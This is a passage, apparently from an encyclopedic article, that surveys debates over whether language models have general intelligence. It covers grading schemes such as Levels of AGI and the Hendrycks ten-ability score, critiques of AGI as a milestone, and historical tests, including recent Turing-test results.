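A more closely related example is a study published in 2025, in which Loru, Quattrociocchi and others had people and language models judge the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, and mentioned missing corroboration or the consequences of being wrong. The models tended to give confident verdicts anyway, even when the input described the evidence as uncertain. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call this "epistemia", meaning that the models substitute plausible wording for an evaluation of the evidence.

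This is useful evidence of overconfidence, at least in the models of that time, but it doesn't quite fit the argument. The models differed from the people in their confidence, which is a difference in behaviour that anyone who scored confidence as well as verdicts would have found. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour alone gives "no insight" into whether a system has judgement or can correct its errors. Their own study suggests the weaker conclusion that a tester needs to look at more of the behaviour.

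The process behind a system's correct answers matters most when it would produce wrong answers in other settings. The essay in The Yale Review describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant very accurately. But it was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because doctors had more often photographed malignant lesions beside one. Its test score was therefore a bad guide to how it would perform in a clinic that photographed every lesion beside a ruler. Psychologists who study babies and animals spend years learning to design experiments that detect such shortcuts, and the essay recommends their methods to AI researchers.

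#### The lookup table

Tim Maudlin's version of the objection, also at Daily Nous, applies even to a machine that makes no mistakes. He imagines a table that lists every possible typed input with a good reply beside it. A machine that only looked up replies in the table could pass any typed test, but the only intelligence involved would belong to the people who filled it in.

Nobody could build a lookup table with a reply to every possible message. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of 100 characters, and the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says it doesn't affect his argument, and he is right that good output doesn't guarantee intelligence.

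But a lookup table is a poor explanation of any real model's success. There are nearly 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any model has weights. A model that reliably adds such numbers can't have stored all the answers, so it must have learned some procedure. That procedure might still be a patchwork that fails on unusual cases, and only more testing would show whether it does.

#### A program that took IQ tests

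A program from 2003 shows how a test designed for people can mislead when a machine takes it. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes about 960 lines of code that searched each question for keywords such as "number" and "sequence". If the question was a number series, the program checked it against common patterns, such as adding the same amount each time. For "wi..nt", which asks for letters that finish one word and begin another, it searched a word list for letters such as "re", which make "wire" and "rent". The list had 25,143 words, according to *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo, 2012).

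The program averaged 96.27 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of 100. It scored over 100 on eight of them, with a best of 112.5, but only 59 and 60 on two others. Sanghi and Dowe helped it a good deal by retyping most of the questions in a format it could read and, when they could not present a multiple-choice question to it, by giving it the average score for guessing. They had not yet written code for many question types, including matrices, directions and odd-one-out.

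This program could solve only a few kinds of puzzle. An IQ score, like a pass in the bar exam, predicts a person's other abilities because human abilities tend to go together, so a language model's IQ score is weak evidence that it can do anything besides answer IQ questions.

Language models differ from the 2003 program in more than size. Sanghi and Dowe wrote rules for particular question types, and a small change of wording could make the rules fail. Nobody wrote such rules for GPT-4, which could also explain its answers and then write a poem about them. The program undermines only one of the several kinds of evidence for AGI that Chen and colleagues used.

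Sanghi and Dowe thought that IQ tests were easy to automate because giving one takes so little intelligence. The examiner reads out a fixed list of questions, whereas the judge in a Turing test can use each answer to choose the next question. This helps only if the judge knows what to ask, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the Turing test is easy to game too. Their example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled some judges with conversational tricks.

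### Whether the standard has dropped

The complaint about definitions goes back at least to October 2023, when Agüera y Arcas and Norvig published their essay. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, a reply written with Ernest Davis, Marcus (2023) called the essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting". Marcus had earlier drawn up criteria for AGI for a proposed bet with Elon Musk, after consulting Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg. The criteria included reliability, and Marcus and Davis said that the models of 2023 could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers or even follow the rules of chess. They asked Legg whether the essay had persuaded him, and took his diplomatic answer as agreement that it had lowered the standard for AGI.

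People who held this view also disputed that having many uses showed general intelligence. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and people later used them to train neural networks and mine cryptocurrency, but that doesn't make the chips AGI. This is a good reply to anyone who argues only from unexpected uses. The comparison is a bit unfair to language models, though, because people had to write new software for each new use of the chips, while a user can give a model a new task in one sentence.

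Marcus and Davis had a better answer to the claim that "the most important parts" of AGI were already in place. They argued that nobody can know which parts matter most until somebody has built the whole thing.

In the podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Bender and Hanna (2023) also accused the essay of moving the goalposts. Enthusiasts accuse critics of the same thing, so the original definition of AGI matters. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant "robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments and tasks", including unfamiliar ones, and that people later weakened the definition, some to good performance across benchmarks and others to the ability to do a large share of economically useful work.

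The early texts only partly support this history. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a system that gets better at new types of problem as it encounters more of them. But in 1997 Gubrud had already defined AGI by the work it could take over from people, so that kind of definition is not a recent weakening of the term.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter's definition, and say that robustness is central to it. The formula rewards adapting to unfamiliar environments, but it does not separately require robustness. An agent that fails badly in some complicated environments can still score well by succeeding in enough simple ones. The score also depends only on the rewards an agent collects, not on how the agent works. The definition therefore helps the critics who say that the standard has dropped, but not those who say that a machine needs the right kind of inner process.

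The early texts also disagree about whether general intelligence requires independence. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a system that controls itself, but in Legg and Hutter's formula the environment supplies the reward, so the agent never has to choose a goal. Quattrociocchi and colleagues list autonomous pursuit of goals among the original criteria. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, thought that Chen and colleagues had dismissed this requirement too quickly with their comparison to an oracle. He found it plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations.

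Critics can therefore fairly say that the standard has been lowered if they are comparing it with Pennachin and Goertzel's, because current models retain little of what they learn after training. Accusing Chen and colleagues of hiding the change is less fair, since they state their definition.

### Which of the critics' facts have dated

No new result could refute the view that even a model that never made a mistake would lack understanding. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also relied on claims about what models could not do in early 2026, and some of those claims no longer hold.

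Mathematics is the clearest case. They wrote that AI proofs of open problems, including some posed by Paul Erdős, mostly came from quickly searching and recombining existing techniques, citing the mathematician Terence Tao. They added that some Erdős problems were open only because few people had tried them. AI has since proved many more new theorems, so its results are no longer limited to a few obscure problems, but the number of theorems doesn't show how original the methods were.

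Quattrociocchi and colleagues said that models struggle with long tasks, lack lasting goals, and depend on people to set their tasks and check the results. The first claim is partly out of date, because models now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But finishing a long job that somebody has assigned doesn't address the other two claims.

The objection that models are unreliable has held up better. The essay in The Yale Review, also from 2026, reports that models lack a sense of when to be confident and struggle with tasks that differ enough from their training data. It quotes Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, as saying in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", even though he thinks that predicting text teaches them about the world. Experiments with altered test questions can test whether models still fail when a problem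 changes slightly.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also used economic evidence, including an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. It is too early to check that forecast. They also cited a 2025 report that only a minority of firms were getting economically meaningful returns from AI. Low returns are poor evidence about intelligence, because a company can hire a brilliant person and gain nothing if it doesn't change how it organises the work.

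## The view that generality comes in degrees, and the view that the label should go

Chen and colleagues say language models have general intelligence, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues say they don't. Other researchers think a yes-or-no answer isn't useful. Some grade AI systems by how general and how capable they are. Others would rather stop using the term AGI, or at least stop treating AGI as an event.

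### Levels of AGI

The best-known grading scheme came from a November 2023 Google DeepMind paper, *Position*, usually known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). Its eight authors included Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel about twenty years earlier. The paper compared nine existing definitions and proposed a scale in place of a single threshold. It modelled the scale on the levels of driving automation, which let engineers discuss a car that drives itself only on motorways without first agreeing on whether it is "self-driving".

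The scale has two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. These are the levels, with examples that Morris and colleagues gave in 2023:

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | Calculator | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
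| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

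From level 2 upwards, a system is compared with people who have the relevant skill. To count as competent at writing English, it has to match the median adult who is literate and fluent in English, not the median of all adults in the world.

Morris and colleagues define a system's overall level as the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. They rated ChatGPT competent at short essays and simple programming but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they called it "Emerging AGI".

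The same scale can also accommodate other people's definitions of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who said in 2023 that AGI was already here, had described level 1. OpenAI's economic definition fits level 4 better, and many other definitions fit level 2. The scheme is most useful for showing when people who disagree about AGI merely have different levels in mind.

Morris and colleagues also separated ability from autonomy, which OpenAI's definition combines. They gave autonomy its own six levels, from a person doing everything to an AI acting alone, and pointed out that people might choose to use even a very capable system only as a consultant.

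It is less clear why ChatGPT counted as general at all. Morris and colleagues considered some "metacognitive" abilities essential to generality, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. ChatGPT could pick up a task within a conversation, but it did not retain what it learned afterwards, and it often made things up when it should have asked. Their scale has no category for partly general systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed five levels of generality instead. At the fourth, an agent can operate successfully across most areas of human cognitive work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a response to Morris and colleagues' division of systems into "narrow" and "general".

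More seriously, nobody can calculate a system's level, because Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks count, how many a system must pass, or whether any are compulsory. They expected the pass mark to be very high but below 100%, since people don't do everything well either. They hoped that researchers would build a test and keep adding new tasks to it. Until someone does, an enthusiast can rate a 2026 model "expert" based on mathematics and programming, while a critic can rate the same model "emerging" based on tasks that require lasting memory.

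Google DeepMind returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a list of the cognitive abilities an AGI should match. The paper still describes a lack of empirical grounding that makes it hard for researchers to communicate progress and for governments to make policy.

OpenAI has also drawn up a five-step scale, which Fortune (2024) compared with DeepMind's levels. OpenAI's scale includes an AI that can do the work of a whole organisation, a step that DeepMind's scale doesn't have. So people who agree that AGI comes in degrees can still disagree about what the degrees measure.

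### A score out of 100

In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scheme that does produce a number. The paper defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". Thirty-three researchers wrote it, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural network research, and Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of language models.

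To decide what that covers, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it over many decades by giving people large numbers of different tests and working out statistically which results tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted its categories into ten abilities and made each worth 10% of the total:

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
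|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information during a task | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from one session to another | 0 | 0 |
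| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reaction times, quick reading and sums | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each row is itself a sum. For GPT-5's on-the-spot reasoning, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 2 points out of 2 for deduction, 2 out of 2 for understanding what other people believe, and 1 out of 1 for planning. It got only 2 out of 4 for induction, which means finding the rule behind a pattern. It got nothing out of 1 for adaptation, in which a person sorts cards and works out the hidden rule only from being told "right" or "wrong". That makes 7, and the ten rows together give

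$$9+10+10+7+4+0+4+4+6+3 = 57.$$

Ten of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, because the scored version of GPT-4 could not handle images or sound. Someone interested only in reasoning about text would want to leave out those ten points.

GPT-4's zero for on-the-spot reasoning is surprising after *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Bubeck thought GPT-4 tracked what other people believe as well as an adult does, while Hendrycks and colleagues gave it 0 out of 2 for the same ability. In one of their sample questions, the model has to say whether a shopper who picks up a can of crisps is likely to know that they are mouldy. Microsoft had tested a different version of the model, which may explain part of the disagreement. The rest is probably due to different standards for how well a model has to do to earn the points. Hendrycks and colleagues describe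 tasks for people to grade by hand, and they accept that different graders could reach different totals.

The standard for full marks is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. By their own account, 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area. A lawyer who has forgotten calculus and can't keep a beat would score below 100%, so a machine with the same abilities would not qualify as AGI. Chen and colleagues objected to tests of general intelligence that ordinary people would fail, and their objection applies here.

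In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, so there is no official score for any 2026 model. The 57% is a fair summary of one model in 2025, but it is weak evidence of how near AI is to the threshold now.

### What a zero should cost

Because the ten abilities count equally, a model with no long-term memory would still score 90% if it had full marks on everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that such a model would have a kind of "amnesia" despite its high score, and they recommended publishing all ten scores beside the total.

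Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wanted to change the total itself. He argued that abilities depend on one another, so an excellent score in mathematics can't make up for having no memory. He replaced the ordinary average with a family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + \dots + s_{10}^{\,p}}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

Each *s* is the model's score on one ability, as a fraction of full marks. The number *p* sets how much a strong ability can make up for a weak one. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak abilities drag the result down more. At *p* = 0 the formula above doesn't work, so mathematicians use the value it approaches, the geometric mean. To find it, one multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. For GPT-5 the product is

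$$0.9 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 \times 0 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.$$

The single zero for memory storage therefore lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to 0%. A model with that zero and full marks on everything else would also score 0%.

Fourati reported 16% for GPT-5 by this method because he replaced every zero with a millionth of full marks, which kept the overall score from being 0%. (He also started from an earlier total of 58%.) The 16% is mostly a result of that substitution. If he had used a hundredth instead, GPT-5 would have scored about 39%. If he had left out memory storage, it would have scored about 58% on the other nine abilities.

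He preferred a measure that averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. He pointed out that GPT-5 scores roughly 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for his measure, because a different range for *p* would have given a different number, and there is no reason to expect a measure of ten abilities to match a test of one.

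The same ten scores can thus support very different statements about GPT-5:

| Method | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| Count only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning | 90% |
| Average all ten abilities | 57% |
| Use Fourati's combined measure | 24% |
| Treat any zero as disqualifying | 0% |

The main objection to grading is that a percentage looks more objective than a yes or no, even though someone has to choose the abilities, their weights and how much a zero lowers the total. Readers who see only the total don't see those choices. Hendrycks and colleagues were open about their choices and said other weights could be reasonable.

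Their scheme does have one protection against choosing abilities for convenience. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists had settled the structure of the ten abilities before anyone argued about language models, so nobody can drop an ability that a model lacks without openly revising the definition. But AI researchers chose the weights and adapted the tests, and covering ten areas does not necessarily test whether a model can cope with new conditions. The categories also come from studies of people, so using them to assess a machine has the same weakness as giving it an IQ test.

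Disqualifying a model for a zero score makes sense if the definition is based on replacing workers, but much less sense if it is based on intelligence. Some people with brain damage can't form new long-term memories but can still reason and hold a conversation. Most of us would call them intelligent, though few of them could hold a demanding job.

### Jaggedness and "jagged AGI"

The uneven scores in the table are an example of jaggedness, a pattern in which an AI system excels at some tasks and fails at others that people find similar or easier. The Yale Review notes that a model can write an accurate summary of a real book and an equally confident summary of a book that doesn't exist. A person who can accurately summarize a real book would rarely summarize a nonexistent one by accident.

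Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, and his co-authors used the term "jagged frontier" for the boundary of what AI can do. In April 2025, he asked whether OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI, in a passage reprinted by Willison (2025). He said he didn't know, given the problems with definitions, but thought they could count as "Jagged AGI". In his view, they were better than people in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that people often needed an expert to find out where to trust them.

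Mollick accepted that one could describe a calculator in much the same way, but answered that the new models could do many intellectual tasks that nobody had specifically trained them to do. "Jagged AGI" therefore means broad ability that may not be reliable. Morris and colleagues could accept this use of the term, since a system can be general on their scale and still be much better at some tasks than others. Marcus has long included reliability in his definition of AGI, so he could not accept it.

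The phrase describes the models of 2025 well, but gives no way to tell whether a particular task lies inside the frontier. The frontier also moves. An interviewer in Sana Labs' *Ethan Mollick* observed that models were already winning mathematics olympiad medals by the time OpenAI could say that ChatGPT correctly counted the Rs in "strawberry". Mollick agreed that the pattern was changing.

Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, argued that if an AI does nine of a job's ten steps brilliantly, the work still waits for a person to do the tenth. Fixing that one weakness can suddenly let the AI do the whole job. One of Fourati's averages, the geometric mean, behaves similarly. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, the ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 60%, but the geometric mean, with zeros replaced by a millionth, would rise from about 15%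 to 54%. Mollick added that some bottlenecks have nothing to do with AI, such as clinical trials, which take just as long even if a model designs the drug in an afternoon.

### Why AGI might not be a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their criticism of AI hype, took this last point much further in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argued that if AGI is so momentous, it should be obvious when somebody has built it. They thought this was more telling than sceptics' usual answer to claims of AGI, which is that nobody agrees on a definition.

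They argued that no level of ability will bring sudden effects. In their view, a company's announcement that it has built AGI, by whatever definition, is "not an actionable event" and has no implications for businesses, developers, policymakers or safety.

Their reason is that inventions take a long time to change an economy. *AI as Normal Technology* divides the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies turn it into products, such as a program that helps people write code. A few people start using the products, perhaps to make simple apps, and eventually everyone else changes how they work. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage, and a test of the model can't show whether the products will be useful.

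The Yale Review essay uses radiology as an example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously read scans better within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, because reading scans is only part of the job. But Hinton may also have been too optimistic about the technology, so the example doesn't show whether the delay came from slow adoption or slow invention.

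Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny that AI could become very capable. In an interview, Narayanan imagined chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI systems. The forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* argues that such systems would be AGI, or close to it. If so, the disagreement is mostly about how quickly AGI would matter.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best against predictions that the economy will change overnight. A change can be important without an obvious date. Nobody can name the day the Industrial Revolution began, and Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome that comparison because the change took generations. The claim that reaching a threshold would have no implications for safety is harder to accept. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "Recursive AI" that could do all the research needed to build better AI. A company could run such a system in its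 own data centres without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt it.

### Who the term serves

Hanna and Bender also want people to stop taking the term seriously, but their reason is how companies and politicians use it. They think it attracts investment and lighter regulation. They also argue that "AGI" now suggests something with awesome power, as "AI" did before marketers overused it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no one-sentence definition of AGI. Ilya Sutskever reportedly led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at OpenAI.

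Hanna and Bender worry that a vague promise can displace real policies. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said people shouldn't worry about AI's effect on the climate because AGI would solve climate change. Hanna and Bender suggest asking anyone who promises or threatens AGI which social problems they want to cover up.

That is a sensible question to ask about Schmidt's remark, which excuses real emissions by appealing to a technology that doesn't exist. But Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as proficient at "one thing", predicting words, which understates what people can do with them. Their argument about how companies use the term would be stronger without that claim.

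By 2025 some executives at companies selling AI were rejecting the term "AGI". Altman said in August that it was "not a super useful term". Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* collected similar remarks. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he had always disliked the term, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce compared its marketing to hypnosis. Gizmodo argued that companies were backing away from the promise of AGI because language models could not reach it.

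Another possible explanation is that an executive might find the term useless because current models already meet some definitions and not others, as Morris and colleagues found. Executives can also switch to a grander term. At the White House in January 2025, the investor Masayoshi Son said that AGI was coming very soon but was not the goal, because superintelligence would follow. The retreat from the term didn't last, and in September 2026 Brockman, Altman's colleague at OpenAI, was saying that AGI had arrived.

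### AI as a cultural technology

Some scholars object to a more basic assumption, that a language model is the sort of thing that can be intelligent. The Yale Review essay describes their view that language models are a cultural and social technology, like writing, the printing press, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. Such technologies let people use information that many others have gathered, and help large groups coordinate. On this view, it makes no more sense to ask whether a chatbot is as intelligent as a person than to ask the same of a library.

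The choice of comparison affects arguments about copyright. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has defended training AI on copyrighted books by asking whether it would be fair use if he read some textbooks and created new knowledge. His argument depends on treating the model as a reader, and would sound much odder as a defence of a library that had copied the books. The comparison also affects regulation, since governments regulate a new medical device differently from something they think might escape human control.

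The essay traces part of the problem to the field's name. In the 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell preferred "complex information processing" to John McCarthy's "artificial intelligence". A more neutral name might have prevented a lot of confusion, though ELIZA's users treated it as a person without such a name to prompt them.

The comparison with libraries explains where a model's knowledge comes from, but not everything a model does with it, such as proving theorems. Markets are a better comparison, because they produce prices that no single trader worked out. But people now give language models a goal and let them carry out long tasks, which looks more like hiring someone than consulting a market. A model can be a cultural technology in its origins and still do much of what people mean by intelligent work, so this view changes how to describe the models but does not settle how capable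 they are.

### Where people still need a threshold

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that researchers should give up AGI as their overriding aim. Its table of definitions includes one by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, who require an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest people. Hendrycks and colleagues require only the abilities of a well-educated adult. Two laboratories pursuing "AGI" under these definitions would be trying to build quite different machines.

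Researchers can manage without the term "AGI", but this is harder for people who have to decide what counts as AGI. Someone who forecasts AGI by 2030 needs a rule for judging whether the forecast came true, and lawmakers who regulate it have to specify which systems the law covers. Microsoft and OpenAI put a definition of AGI in their contract, so a declaration that it has been achieved could affect at least those two businesses.

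The threshold can be a specific dangerous ability rather than AGI. Anthropic's safety policy, first published in 2023, sets levels according to the dangerous things a model can do and the precautions each level requires. Hendrycks and colleagues also define several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a new pandemic virus and one that can attack power grids and financial systems. A government worried about pandemics would do better to test whether a model can engineer such a virus than to wait for it to reach 100% on ten abilities, because one of the ten, which covers keeping a musical beat and telling voices apart, has little to do with that risk.

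Specific thresholds are less useful to forecasters, because many people want to know when machines will be able to do most of what humans do, which is a question about breadth. Forecasters can at least write down a definition and keep to it. Forecasts of "Competent AGI", of a 100% score and of AGI by OpenAI's definition could all be right and still give three different years.

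## Would earlier observers have called these systems AGI?

People who think AGI has arrived often say that anyone from a few decades ago would agree with them. A friend of the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard argued in Scientific American that if people in 1995 could try today's AI, most of them would call its intelligence humanlike or even superhuman. If that is right, people who deny that AGI exists may have raised their standards since then.

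Nobody in 1995 would have said "AGI", because the earliest known use of the term is from 1997. The claim that earlier observers would have called these systems AGI therefore has to mean that they would have recognised them as what people later called AGI. This claim combines two predictions. The first is that someone from 1995 or 2010 would be convinced after spending an afternoon with a current model. The second is that the same person would still be convinced after checking the model against standards they already held.

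### First impressions

Earlier observers would almost certainly have called these systems AGI at first. Béchard mentions systems that talk fluently about science, build a website in seconds, translate speech as people talk and draft a usable will. He suggests that people in the 1990s might have got their nuclear weapons ready on seeing them.

But amazement is weak evidence of general intelligence, as people's reactions to ELIZA showed in the 1960s.

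A visitor from the past would also make assumptions about what else the machine could do. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might refuse a game because it would rather talk about poetry. If he had seen only the record of Deep Blue's games, he might well have concluded that it was generally intelligent, until he learned that it could only play chess.

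### What people meant in 2010

The best evidence of what earlier observers would have concluded on reflection is what people wrote before these systems existed. Without that evidence, it is too easy to imagine someone from 2010 who shares one's own opinion.

In an online debate in December 2025, some people argued that AGI in the 2010 sense had arrived by about 2021. They said a machine only had to play chess and talk about the game, including how it felt to play, and that many language models can do that. They thought the AI industry had since redefined the term as something much more demanding, such as a system that could replace all of an AI company's programmers.

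Others replied that nobody had agreed on such a standard in 2010. Goertzel and Pennachin had admitted in the preface to their book that "general intelligence" was not fully defined. The closest thing to a common, testable standard was about jobs. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, wrote in 2005 that human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. He wanted engineers to get there by building general-purpose systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, as people do, rather than by writing a separate program for each job. Goertzel quoted this goal in a 2014 survey of AGI research.

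The written record supports the reply. In their 2012–2013 survey of AI experts, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom also asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The people who proposed the chess-and-conversation standard cited nobody from 2010 who had called it sufficient, although a program that met it does sound like the one Hofstadter imagined.

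They were right, though, that none of these older standards required a machine to do research mathematics or improve its own design. Someone who requires those abilities before calling a system AGI is, in that respect, asking for more than Nilsson did.

### Seven tests and their outcomes

By January 2020 people had proposed several tests of human-level or general intelligence. These are some of the best known:

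| Test | What the machine must do | What a pass would mean, according to its proposer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game (Alan Turing, 1950) | Chat by text so that a judge can't reliably tell it from a person | There is no good reason to deny that it thinks | Passed in a five-minute version in 2025 |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet (2002) | The same, in two-hour interviews | Human-level intelligence | Open until the end of 2029 |
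| Employment test (Nilsson, 2005) | Do the jobs that people do for pay | Human-level AI | Not passed |
| Coffee test (attributed to Steve Wozniak) | Enter a stranger's home and make coffee | AGI | No well-known pass |
| Winograd Schema Challenge (Hector Levesque, 2010) | Use common sense to work out what pronouns refer to | Understanding of language | Passed in 2019 |
| Robot student test (Goertzel, 2012) | Take university classes alongside people and earn a degree | Human-level AGI | Models pass exams but have not gone through university as students |
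| "Weakly general AI" (Metaculus, 2020) | Pass four different tests with one system | Weakly general AI | Still open in October 2025 |

The two clear passes are on short tests that a machine can take entirely in text. A language model can't attempt the coffee test without a robot. Robots have made coffee in kitchens and offices that their makers had prepared them for, but the test, as Scientific American describes it, takes place in a stranger's home, where the robot has to find the machine, the mugs and the coffee.

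People sometimes make the older tests easier when they retell them. An anonymous blog post, *Artificial general intelligence* (2026), describes the employment test as doing one economically important job at least as well as people do it. A program that only translated contracts might pass that version. Nilsson's original test measured the fraction of all jobs that machines could do, and he warned against relying on special-purpose systems.

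The same post says that language models can pass degree-level exams without attending the classes. That is impressive, but attending the classes is a large part of Goertzel's test. A student learns from teachers over several years and has to remember in the third year what they learned in the first. A model that already knows the material before the course starts has not shown that it can learn this way.

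#### One system or several

The last test in the table comes from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) required a single system to do four things. It would have to pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition. It would also have to score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and explore every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. According to Metaculus (2023), a typical college-educated person should find all of this easy.

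Language models can now easily solve the schemas and the SAT mathematics. In October 2025 the forecasters still did not expect a single system to pass all four tests until 17 October 2027. They may have been too cautious, but requiring a single system was sensible. If different programs pass different tests, the company that owns them has a broad range of abilities, but it is possible that none of the programs is general.

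The AGI Society raised the same issue when it examined claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Within days of those claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra then converted it into a form that a computer could check. The proposed proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do, but only the conversion is evidence of what Astra can do.

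The AGI Society drew up a table comparing Astra's results with older proposals, including the imitation game and the coffee, student and employment tests. Its entries for the imitation game and the Lovelace test rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. Astra had done well on many newer benchmarks, but nobody had tested it directly on some of the abilities in the older proposals. So the people who announced AGI in September 2026 were not reporting that their model had passed the tests people set before 2020.

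The Society's table includes one much more recent proposal, a list of ten very different tasks by Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They said that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. They wrote the list after ChatGPT came out, so it doesn't show what earlier observers would have thought.

### The Turing test

In Turing's original game, a man and a woman exchange written messages with an interrogator, and the man pretends to be the woman. Turing proposed putting a machine in the game and seeing whether the interrogator could still tell who was who. He set no length or pass mark, but he predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. People often treat those figures as the rules of the test, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that they belong to a separate prediction.

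Jones and Bergen ran the version with five-minute conversations, with 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, some as the interrogator and others as the human contestant. The interrogator chatted with the person and the machine on a split screen. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages per game.

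The researchers told some of the models only to convince the interrogator that they were human. They gave others a persona as well: a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang, wrote very short messages and left out full stops. This is how often the interrogators took each machine for the person:

| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
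| Llama 3.1 (made by Meta) with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

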